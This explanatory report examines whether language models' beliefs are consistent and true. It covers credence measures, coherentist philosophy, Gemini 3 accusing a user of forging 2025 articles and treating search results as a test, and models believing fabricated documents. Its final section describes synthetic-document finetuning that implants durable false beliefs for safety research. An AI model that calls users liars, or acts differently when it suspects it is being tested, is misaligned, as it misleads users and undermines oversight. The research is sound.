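# Consistency and Truth in the Beliefs of Language Models

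## What it means for a model's beliefs to be consistent, and to be true

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and people ask them about nearly everything. Whether their answers agree with one another is a separate question from whether they agree with the facts.

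A model with consistent beliefs can have fewer true ones than a model that contradicts itself. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1937. Suppose a model gives both dates correctly but then says the Golden Gate is older. Two of its three answers are right, but the three cannot all be true. A second model dates the Golden Gate to 1927 and the Sydney bridge to 1932, and also says the Golden Gate is older. Its answers are consistent, so anyone scoring for consistency alone would rank it above the first model, even though only one of its answers is right.

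### The terms

In this report, a model's belief is a claim that the model treats as true across many different questions and tasks, whatever the right philosophical account of belief may be. If a model names Madrid as the capital of Spain but sends a traveller who wants to see the Spanish parliament to Barcelona, it has no settled belief, in this sense, about which city is the capital. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.

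Self-consistency is agreement among a model's own beliefs. They contain no contradiction, and the credences obey the laws of probability, so that a credence of 0.7 in rain goes with 0.3 in no rain. (Machine-learning papers often use "self-consistency" for something else, namely taking the most frequent answer among several samples from one model. That is a majority vote.)

Coherence is self-consistency plus mutual support, so that each belief is more likely given the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives an example of a set that is consistent but not coherent: Joan is sitting, 2 + 2 = 4, and tomorrow is Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives three claims that do support each other: John was at the scene of the robbery, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John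 paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. None of these follows logically from the other two, but each is more probable given the others, which is roughly how the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined coherence in 1946. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, complain that recent philosophy has tended to blur the difference between consistency and coherence by counting any set of attitudes as coherent if it is not incoherent. Writers on probability also blur it, by calling credences "coherent" whenever they obey the probability laws.

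Accuracy is agreement between beliefs and facts. A plain belief is either accurate or inaccurate, while a credence can be accurate to different degrees. A credence of 0.9 is more accurate than one of 0.6 if the claim is true, and less accurate if it is false.

How does one read a credence off a language model? The model does work with probabilities, but they are probabilities of the wrong things. Given a run of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a token is not a claim. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a bridge. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probability it gives to every form of assent ("yes", "sure", "indeed"). Call the sum as(p). Do the same for every form of dissent, call that ds(p), and ignore the rest, such as a polite refusal to discuss the subject.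 Then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If assent gets 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasions the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, because each comes from a separate question. Hofweber and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that they can test the model's rationality by checking whether the two add up to 1. The method measures only what a model will affirm, and they concede that it would fail on a model that had learned to lie.

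### Whether models have beliefs at all

Hofweber and colleagues argue that models need not have beliefs just because people learn facts from them, since people also learn facts from dictionaries and from animal tracks in the snow, which know nothing. They are willing to grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but they doubt that these states are beliefs because of what the states are for. The standard of correctness for a belief is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining oneself as the head chef of a French restaurant. The states of a pretrained model, meaning one trained only to predict text, are good if they help to predict the text. If a false but simpler picture of the world led to better predictions, it would be the correct one for the model to have. On this view a purely pretrained model has no beliefs,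 though further training that rewards truthfulness, or a link to the world through a camera, might make truth the standard for its states.

A second doubt is where in the model a belief would be. Researchers can ask a model a question and see which answer it gives the higher probability. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. The two methods often disagree. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared them in *Cognitive Dissonance* on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. On a set of true and false factual claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. The gap was much smaller on science exam questions, with 84.1% for the answers and 88.6% for the probe, and it was under one percentage point on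 general yes/no questions.

Liu and colleagues looked for cases where the model might have known the truth and said something else, with the probe confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. They found a significant number only in the collection of assertions. Elsewhere, either the probe or the answer usually had low confidence, or each did better on a different part of the questions. A weighted average of the two raised the science score to 90.5%. The comparison also favoured the probe, which had been trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without such training. After training on the same kind of question-and-answer pairs, GPT-2 XL did better than the probe on two of the three collections. So a probe can find information in a model without it being clear that the model believes anything in the sense above.

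The best recent evidence that language models have beliefs comes from their behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave a model 16 different requests about each case, including requests for a probability, requests for a decision, and offers of a bet. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all the responses. For the most capable models, it largely could. A number inferred from the stated probabilities predicted the decisions, and vice versa, well enough to rank cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. This is close to a direct test of belief as defined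 here, but it doesn't test accuracy, since a number could predict all of a model's responses about a patient and still be a wrong estimate of the patient's risk of kidney disease.

How firmly a model holds a belief is a separate question, which Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) studied in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* They argued with sixteen models, eight available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, about five plain truths, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They offered no evidence against these truths, only appeals to friendship and general scepticism, such as doubts about scientific sources that a model cannot personally verify. Across the models, they found lines of conversation that led to a reversal or suspension of judgment, though some of the newer models held out longer. They take this as evidence against calling these five commitments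 core beliefs, but leave open whether the models have more ordinary beliefs.

Whether language models really have beliefs is unsettled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have genuine intentionality, the property of being about something, while *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends ascribing mental states to them in a modest sense, much as people ascribe beliefs to animals. Studying consistency and accuracy does not require settling this question, because a capable model's responses are regular enough to be compared with each other and with the facts.

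### What consistency rules out

True claims cannot contradict one another, because the world they describe contains no contradictions. A model whose beliefs were all true would therefore be consistent. If a model's beliefs contradict one another, at least one of them must be false, but the contradiction does not show which.

A model's beliefs can be consistent without all being true. If n yes/no claims are logically independent, so that the answers to some never settle the answer to another, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible sets of answers. All of these sets are consistent, but only one is entirely true. With ten claims, 1,023 of the 1,024 consistent sets contain at least one mistake.

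Real claims are seldom all independent. If p implies q, then p cannot be true while q is false, which rules out one of the four combinations. Many such implications may leave few combinations possible. Consistency is then useful if there is something reliable to start from, because someone who knows p can infer q, though someone who wrongly accepts p can infer q just as easily. Checking consistency is also harder than it sounds. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered testing 138 beliefs with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would take more than twenty billion years, even if each line took only as long as light needs to cross a proton.

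A believer can be right about nearly everything and still be inconsistent. Suppose a historian's book makes 300 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the book has none is about 5%. The historian believes each claim but also sensibly believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere, and these beliefs cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, and some of them hold that the historian should keep all of the beliefs. Dropping the admission of error would restore consistency but make the historian's view of the book worse. Using credences avoids the inconsistency, since a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.05 in all of them together breaks no law of probability.

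### A coherent system cut off from the world

Coherence requires beliefs to support one another as well as be consistent. Coherentism is the theory that beliefs are justified by belonging to a coherent system. The standard complaint against it, the isolation objection, is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so if nothing in the theory gives experience a role, there is little reason to expect a coherent system to match the world outside it. A related objection is that for any coherent system, there are others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. For example, "I am a coffee cup" fits very well with "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

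Laurence BonJour gave the best-known coherentist reply in 1985. Some beliefs, which he called cognitively spontaneous, arise without inference or choice, as when someone looks up and finds themselves believing that there is a computer on the desk. On his account, a system can contain empirical knowledge only if it includes the belief that a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true. Experience then affects the system through beliefs that the rest of it did not produce, and these beliefs limit which systems a person can continue to hold.

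The reply works to the extent that it relies on more than coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism notes that most influential coherentists give a special role to beliefs close to experience, and that critics often classify the result as a weak form of the rival theory, foundationalism. BonJour later gave up coherentism. For a language model, the equivalent of a spontaneous belief would be an outside signal, meaning information from a source other than the model, such as a trusted label, a search result, a program's output or an observed outcome.

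Agreement among independent sources can strengthen a claim if each source is somewhat reliable on its own. Lewis used the example of witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose a claim has a 50% probability at first and each witness is right 60% of the time. One report raises the probability to 60%, two agreeing reports raise it to 69%, and three raise it to 77%. If each witness is right only half the time, it stays at 50% no matter how many agree. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that independent reports provide no evidence together if none provides any alone. Independence matters as much as credibility, because a witness who copies the first one adds nothing.

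Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that even when witnesses are credible and independent, no informative measure of coherence always gives the higher score to the set that is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Some philosophers dispute the assumptions behind these proofs. Angere's computer simulations suggest that, on almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is still more probable in most cases.

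### When consistency does improve accuracy

For credences there is a stronger result, and it ties consistency directly to accuracy. Score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the scores. Forecasters know this measure as the Brier score. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p. The two add up to 1.2, which breaks the laws of probability. Here is how it fares against two pairs that obey them:

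| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Squared error if p is true | Squared error if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.805 |

Moving from credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the squared error whether p is true or false. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, some set that obeys those laws has a lower squared error in every possible case. The second set is said to "dominate" the first. De Finetti presented this as a fact about a game with money penalties. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, applied the argument to accuracy itself, extended it to a wider family of error measures, and concluded that anyone who aims at the truth should obey the laws, whatever the financial consequences.

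We can see why this works by plotting the credences as a point, with the credence in p on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-p on the vertical axis. The corner (1, 0) represents p being true, the corner (0, 1) represents p being false, and the pairs that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on this line to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras, the squared distance from (0.7, 0.5) to either corner is its squared distance to the line, which is 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) to that corner. Moving to (0.6, 0.4) removes the 0.02 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the error falls by the same amount whether p is true or false.

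The pair 0.95 and 0.05 is also on the line, so it is just as self-consistent. It is nearly perfect if p is true, but if p is false its inaccuracy is 1.805, far more than the 0.74 of the inconsistent pair that the model started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) also states the second half of the theorem, that nothing dominates a set of credences that already obeys the laws of probability. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.95 or the reverse, and only evidence about p can settle which is better.

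Sometimes a change that is guaranteed to reduce error does worse on average than one that is not. The same entry describes an objection by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in which someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The nearest consistent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers the error however the coin lands but ignores the known chance of heads. The obvious alternative is to keep 0.7 for heads and cut tails to 0.3. If the coin lands tails, this raises the error from 0.65 to 0.98. But averaged over the coin's actual chances, the error is 0.42 with this change, 0.465 with the guaranteed improvement, and 0.51 with the original credences.

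So consistency and accuracy are compatible goals, but a model can become consistent and less accurate by changing the wrong belief. The first of the two bridge models could remove its contradiction by changing its belief about which bridge is older, which would make all three of its beliefs true. It could also change its date for the Golden Gate to 1927, which would leave only one of them true.

### Why predicting text secures neither property

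Pretraining adjusts a model to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. This training objective includes no penalty for contradictions. People write both that p and that not-p, so a good predictor has to expect both. Hofweber and colleagues point out that if the text is contradictory enough, a model could end up with a credence above 0.5 in both a claim and its negation without having done anything wrong as a predictor of text. They contrast this with human learners, who may get conflicting evidence but learn from a world that is itself consistent.

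The training objective encourages accuracy somewhat more than consistency, because much of what people write is true, and a true picture of the world often helps to predict what they write next. But the model learns about the world only through that writing. When writers share a mistake, the objective favours repeating it, and when a passage begins like a horoscope, the objective favours continuing in the same style, even if the content is false.

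Later training changes how a model answers, but the effects of pretraining persist. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters can reward truthfulness, but, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, they can reward only what they themselves take to be true. Because pretraining still has an effect, it is hard to tell whether a chatbot that contradicts itself is being irrational or has accurately learned from contradictory text. Distinguishing these explanations would require a model whose training text contained a known amount of contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion experiment of this kind, in which they pretrained a new model from scratch on a small, partly artificial set of texts. The model's internal probabilities appeared to follow the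 degree of incoherence in the data.

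## Gemini 3 and the year 2025: rejecting evidence that does not fit

Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access and tried it the day before, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). When he told the model that the year was 2025, it did not believe him. In a post quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Karpathy wrote that it kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it or playing some elaborate joke.

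Karpathy showed the model articles and images from 2025, and it called them fakes and accused him of making them with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" that supposedly showed real Wikipedia entries were machine-written, and it pointed to tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs of forgery. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to switch on the model's web search tool. Once he did, the model searched the internet and accepted that he had been right. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it also apologised.

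This was one conversation, and Karpathy told it as a funny story. He suspected that he was using an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt. A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every conversation, and it often includes the date. If this one gave an old date, the model had a better reason to doubt Karpathy than the public version would have.

The model's claims were consistent with one another, but they all depended on a wrong date. If the year were 2024, an article about events in late 2025 would have to be fake, and someone who kept presenting such articles would probably be making them.

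### Where the wrong year comes from

A model's training data stop at some date, which developers call its knowledge cutoff. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives January 2025 for the Gemini 3 family and recommends the search tool for anything more recent. Gemini 3 was therefore about ten months out of date when it came out, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same cutoff. The gap was shorter for Claude Opus 4.7, which was in use by April 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data.

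The cutoff is often imprecise. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that developers state a cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable, but this doesn't guarantee that the model saw no later data. The real cutoff may be a few months after the stated one.

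A model can't learn from its training text when people will be using it, and the date the text suggests is, if anything, too early. People go on writing about any given month for years, so the last few months before a cutoff make up little of the data. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by giving pretrained models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and checking whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was", "were") or in the present or future ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the present or future is more likely is, in effect, the model's current year. That year was one or two years before the cutoff for eight of the 13 models tested, the same year as the cutoff for four, and a year after it for one.

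### How suspicion protects a belief

An article from 2025 contradicts the belief that the year is 2024. A model can remove the contradiction by changing its mind about the year, but then it also has to doubt what it believes about who holds office, which products are the newest and much else. Or it can add a single belief, that the user is lying, and keep everything else. Both routes lead to a consistent set of beliefs, and the second disturbs far fewer of them. (This describes the model's answers. Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 went through these steps internally.)

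Bayes' rule, which says how a credence should change with new evidence, shows when the suspicion is reasonable. Let E be the event that the user produces an article from 2025. Then

$$P(2025 \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid 2025)\,P(2025)}{P(E \mid 2025)\,P(2025) + P(E \mid \text{not } 2025)\,P(\text{not } 2025)}$$

Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.05 that it is 2025, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the user producing such an article if it is. The new credence depends on how likely the user would be to produce a fake if it were not 2025. If that probability is 0.3, the new credence is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.285), or about 0.14, and the model should still think the article is probably a fake. If that probability is only 0.001, the new credence is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.00095), or about 0.98. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the same article can be much stronger evidence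 for one reader than for another.

Showing the model more articles need not raise its credence further, because they all came from the same person, Karpathy. If each one counted as independent evidence, three would raise the credence from 0.05 to 0.59. But suppose that, if it is not 2025, a third of the people who insist that it is are pranksters, that a prankster produces a convincing article with probability 0.9, and that nobody else ever produces one. That gives the figure of 0.3 for the first article. After seeing it, the model can be sure that if the year is not 2025, this user is a prankster. The probability that a prankster produces a second article is 0.9, the same as the probability of seeing one if the year were 2025, so the second article and any later ones leave the credence at 0.14.

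A search engine avoids this problem because a prankster doesn't control its results, so they are independent evidence, unlike the user's second article. If a page of results full of 2025 dates has probability 0.9 if the year is 2025 and 0.001 otherwise, seeing it raises the credence that the year is 2025 from 0.14 to 0.99.

The starting credence of 0.05 is hard to defend, though. People always use a model after its cutoff, usually by several months and often by more than a year, and a model could know this about itself. If the model started with a credence of 0.9 that it is 2025, even the dubious article, with its 0.3 chance of being a fake, would raise that to 0.96. Gemini 3 could have gone wrong by being too suspicious of Karpathy, by having a poor idea of its own situation, or both, and we can't tell which from Karpathy's story.

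### When search results look fake too

Other users have described Gemini treating the present as fiction even with search switched on. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) reports that Gemini nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, but only after working through the real world as a complicated hypothetical. When asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the search results, dated 2026, as suggesting an "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were the most advanced, it treated GPT-5.2 in its reasoning as a hypothetical future model. On a question about the vice president hosting a talk show, it called the results "almost certainly simulated". The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, which Gemini took as further evidence that someone was testing it.

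The problem is older than Gemini 3. On Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user described showing the previous model a picture from a security camera. The model said the year was wrong. The user played along and persuaded it that they were sending it information from the future, so it kept believing it was April 2024. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user reported that Gemini gave them made-up links in a coding tool, then explained why it thought 2026 had not yet happened.

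These are anecdotes, and since people post their strangest conversations, we can't tell from them how often such things happen. But they suggest a limit to the argument about search. Unlike a prankster, someone who has built a test environment can fake a search engine's results. If a model thinks it may be in a test, the probability of seeing those results in 2024 is higher than 0.001, and they become much weaker evidence that the year is 2025. "This is a test" is therefore a harder belief to dislodge than "this user is lying", because it explains away evidence from every source.

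A search tool also can't help if the model doesn't use it. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that it then blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. Like Gemini, ChatGPT kept its picture of the world and explained the user's claim as the result of someone's deception, although it treated the user as the victim rather than the liar.

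Wired called this expected behaviour because the version of ChatGPT it used had a September 2024 cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagrees, and has the better argument. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the raid, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone can't explain the first answer. Chatbots don't search for every question because searching takes time and money. An automated system selects which questions need a search, and it probably misclassified Wired's question as one that stored information could answer.

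Sometimes a true belief helps a false one persist. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president. Otherwise the model would use its correct belief that Trump had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election to deny that he was in office. Anthropic dropped the passage for Opus 4.7, which has a later training cutoff.

### Models that believe documents too easily

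Models should not simply believe what people tell them, because anyone could then persuade a model that a law had changed or that a drug was now safe at ten times the dose. Gemini 3 was right to think that people can fake articles and images, and it would have been right not to believe Karpathy if he had insisted that the year was 1985. In most experiments, the models make the opposite error and accept a false document over a true belief.

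*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the term "context-memory conflict" for cases where the text given to a model contradicts what it learned in training. It distinguishes these from conflicts between two supplied documents and conflicts within the model's own stored knowledge. Researchers usually create a context-memory conflict by asking a model a question with no document attached, recording its answer, and then asking again with a passage that gives a different answer. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 400 examples from each of two datasets. The model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than its own earlier answer in 88% of cases on one dataset and 98% on the other. These count as good scores even though the passages were false, because the datasets are meant to test whether a model follows the text it has been given.

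How a passage reads strongly affects whether a model accepts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments that seem to disagree. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues made false passages by swapping one name for another, and models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Newer models are also vulnerable. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from stored knowledge, but only 33.7% when it also saw a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge.

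Facts that change are an important exception. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the best predictor of a model resisting a supplied passage is whether the fact varies over time or is open to dispute, which predicts resistance better than how well known the fact is. This is unfortunate, because facts that change over time are the ones a model most needs to update from new documents. The finding also fits what happened to Karpathy, since the date is always changing.

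The same models can be too suspicious or too trusting, depending on the question. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gave recent models news passages and asked them to forecast share prices, elections, sports results and economic figures. When the passages included an invented article that supported the opposite forecast, the models reversed 82% of their forecasts on the stock questions and 74% on the rest. In a comparison with a genuine article in the same position, the invented article changed 64% of the stock decisions and 52% of the others, while the genuine one changed 22% and 17%. Only 4 to 6% of the models' written explanations included any doubt that the invented event had happened.

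Zhang and Stadie then showed four of the models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models answered yes for 98% of the invented articles but also for 46% of the genuine ones, so a yes was only weak evidence that an article was fake. The models had no way to check events after their cutoff, and real news could look as strange to them as invented news. They did better when they could compare passages, picking out the fake 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was fabricated. So these models had no settled belief about the invented events, because they called an event fake in answer to one question and relied on it in answer to another.

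Judging a report by how plausible it sounds will always risk rejecting true reports, because unlikely things happen. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that had to judge videos by their content alone. The model dismissed a real construction site accident, in which a steel bar impaled someone, as highly improbable and therefore fake.

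### Telling a model the date

The easiest remedy is to put the date and any important news in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the one for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, which instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would if talking to someone in the present. If a user mentions a later event, Claude should recognise that it "often can't know either way" and say so. This avoids both errors, since Claude neither calls the user a liar nor takes their word for it. Willison quotes a notice that Anthropic also added to the prompt for Claude Opus 5, about the suspension of access to some Anthropic models under US export controls, which happened after the training data ended. Claude is told to confirm the suspension if asked, and to search for anything newer when it can.

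However, a model that repeats the date from its prompt may not apply it elsewhere. Van Adrichem and colleagues set the current year in the system prompt to each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. For each one, they asked the model for the current year and gave it the verb test described above. Their main model was a version of OLMo2-1B, a very small open model, that they had trained with a year in its system prompt. It named the year it had been given in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs matched that year in only 1.7%. Whatever year was in the prompt, the verbs implied a current year between 2019 and 2030.

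Larger and newer models showed the same split, though less sharply in some cases. Qwen3.5-27B named the right year every time, and its verbs matched that year 53.3% of the time, the best result of any model tested. Qwen3.5-9B also named the right year every time, but its verbs matched in only 1.1% of cases. The verb test is narrow, and a model that fails it could still correctly work out how long ago something happened. Even so, the results show that a model can be made to state a fact without using it everywhere.

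van Adrichem and colleagues also tried changing the small model itself. Further training on data with every year shifted by a fixed amount changed the year that the model named, but it brought the verbs along only when the new year was fairly close to the present. Editing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could shift the verbs to within six years of the target in all eight cases, but then the model still said that it was 2022 or 2023. None of these methods changed both reliably, although other researchers have trained models on invented documents and produced false beliefs that hold up across many kinds of question and survive argument.

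## False facts implanted by training on invented documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models to believe false claims, such as that bakers should heat the oven to 450°F (232°C) for a cake instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). They wanted to know whether the models would treat a claim as true wherever it was relevant or only repeat it when asked. The answer matters to safety researchers because if they could make a model believe that nobody was monitoring it, for example, they could see how it behaves under that belief. The experiment also shows the effects of consistency without truth, because the researchers knew which belief was false and controlled all the new evidence for it.

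### How to implant a false belief

Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, further trains a model on documents that another model has written. The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. In the description about cakes, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add olive oil, vinegar, boiling water and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter. The description also gives reasons and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too many questions open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. A detailed description can settle such questions in advance, so that the documents don't contradict each other.

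A language model then lists kinds of document in which the claim could appear, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them once. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for each claim, at a cost of around $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the text, much as in pretraining.

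The web pages help stop the model from bringing up the claim where it doesn't belong. Without such precautions, a model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio might mention it in advice on careers in healthcare policy. For the same reason, each invented document began with a short tag that the model was given but not trained to predict. The model could then learn to bring up the claim after the tag, and to believe it without constantly mentioning it.

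The researchers compared this training with two methods that take less compute, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts asserting the claim, and the researchers used whichever worked best. AlphaEdit directly changes the weights in the layer where the model seems to store a fact, so that "the best temperature for baking cakes" leads to "450°F" instead of "350°F". It is meant to leave other facts unchanged. AlphaEdit can only handle short associations like this, so the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence claims.

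They tested 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example | Relation to what the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days and never imposed them | Nothing in the training data contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
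| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but conflicts with technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law; cakes bake at 450°F | Obviously false |

### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in distantly related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as true.

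For the distant tasks, the researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Maintenance costs depend on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and discarded answers that did not clearly fit either.

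Both the trained models and the prompted ones used most of the false claims in these tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the false claims. One such claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a university should add psychology courses to its finance degree, the trained model recommended them, citing the invented research, and so did the prompted model. The AlphaEdit model gave the arguments on each side and never mentioned the claim.

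Models trained on a false fact were more likely to maintain it when challenged than models prompted with it. Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against it, but the invented documents reported that it passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models answered that it had failed.

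The trained model also kept defending the false claim when Claude Sonnet 4 argued against it for four turns. When Claude questioned the narrow margin, the trained model attributed the result to high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from the invented documents. The prompted model had a similar story available but eventually conceded that its account did not make sense. When asked what was wrong with a text containing the falsehood, the trained models usually failed to find it, except on the least plausible claims.

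For the internal test, the researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements. Except for the most egregious claims, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the probes did the same for prompted models, which stopped asserting the claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

In a stricter test that gave the probes a better chance of detecting falsehoods, researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on invented documents to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They then trained probes on statements labelled true or false from all the topics but one, and tested them on the remaining topic. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. The model's internal activations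 therefore usually differed between implanted falsehoods and truths, but the difference may not have reflected disbelief, because the probes partly responded to how normal a statement sounded, and the invented documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text.

The Kansas vote and the other claims that contradicted something the model had learned are better evidence that the method can replace a belief than the claims about events after the cutoff. For the later events, the researchers had chosen surprising real ones, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the model often treated the false versions as more likely even before training.

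### Why consistent documents worked

To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones. These contradicted the description in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with a different aim each time. Making the documents consistent with the description produced much stronger belief, as did making them state the claim more directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

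The model believed the claims about equally whether the researchers rewrote the final documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents vaguer, so a loss of apparent credibility may not have been the reason.

Warning the model that the documents were false often didn't stop it from believing them. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. A notice calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" had similar results. The model could recognise such documents as false when asked about them, but it didn't apply that judgement while learning from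 them, whereas a person might remember articles marked as fabrications without believing them.

Training the model to pretend did prevent belief. The researchers trained it on conversations, each with a system prompt stating that the claims were false and that the model must act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model did not believe the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

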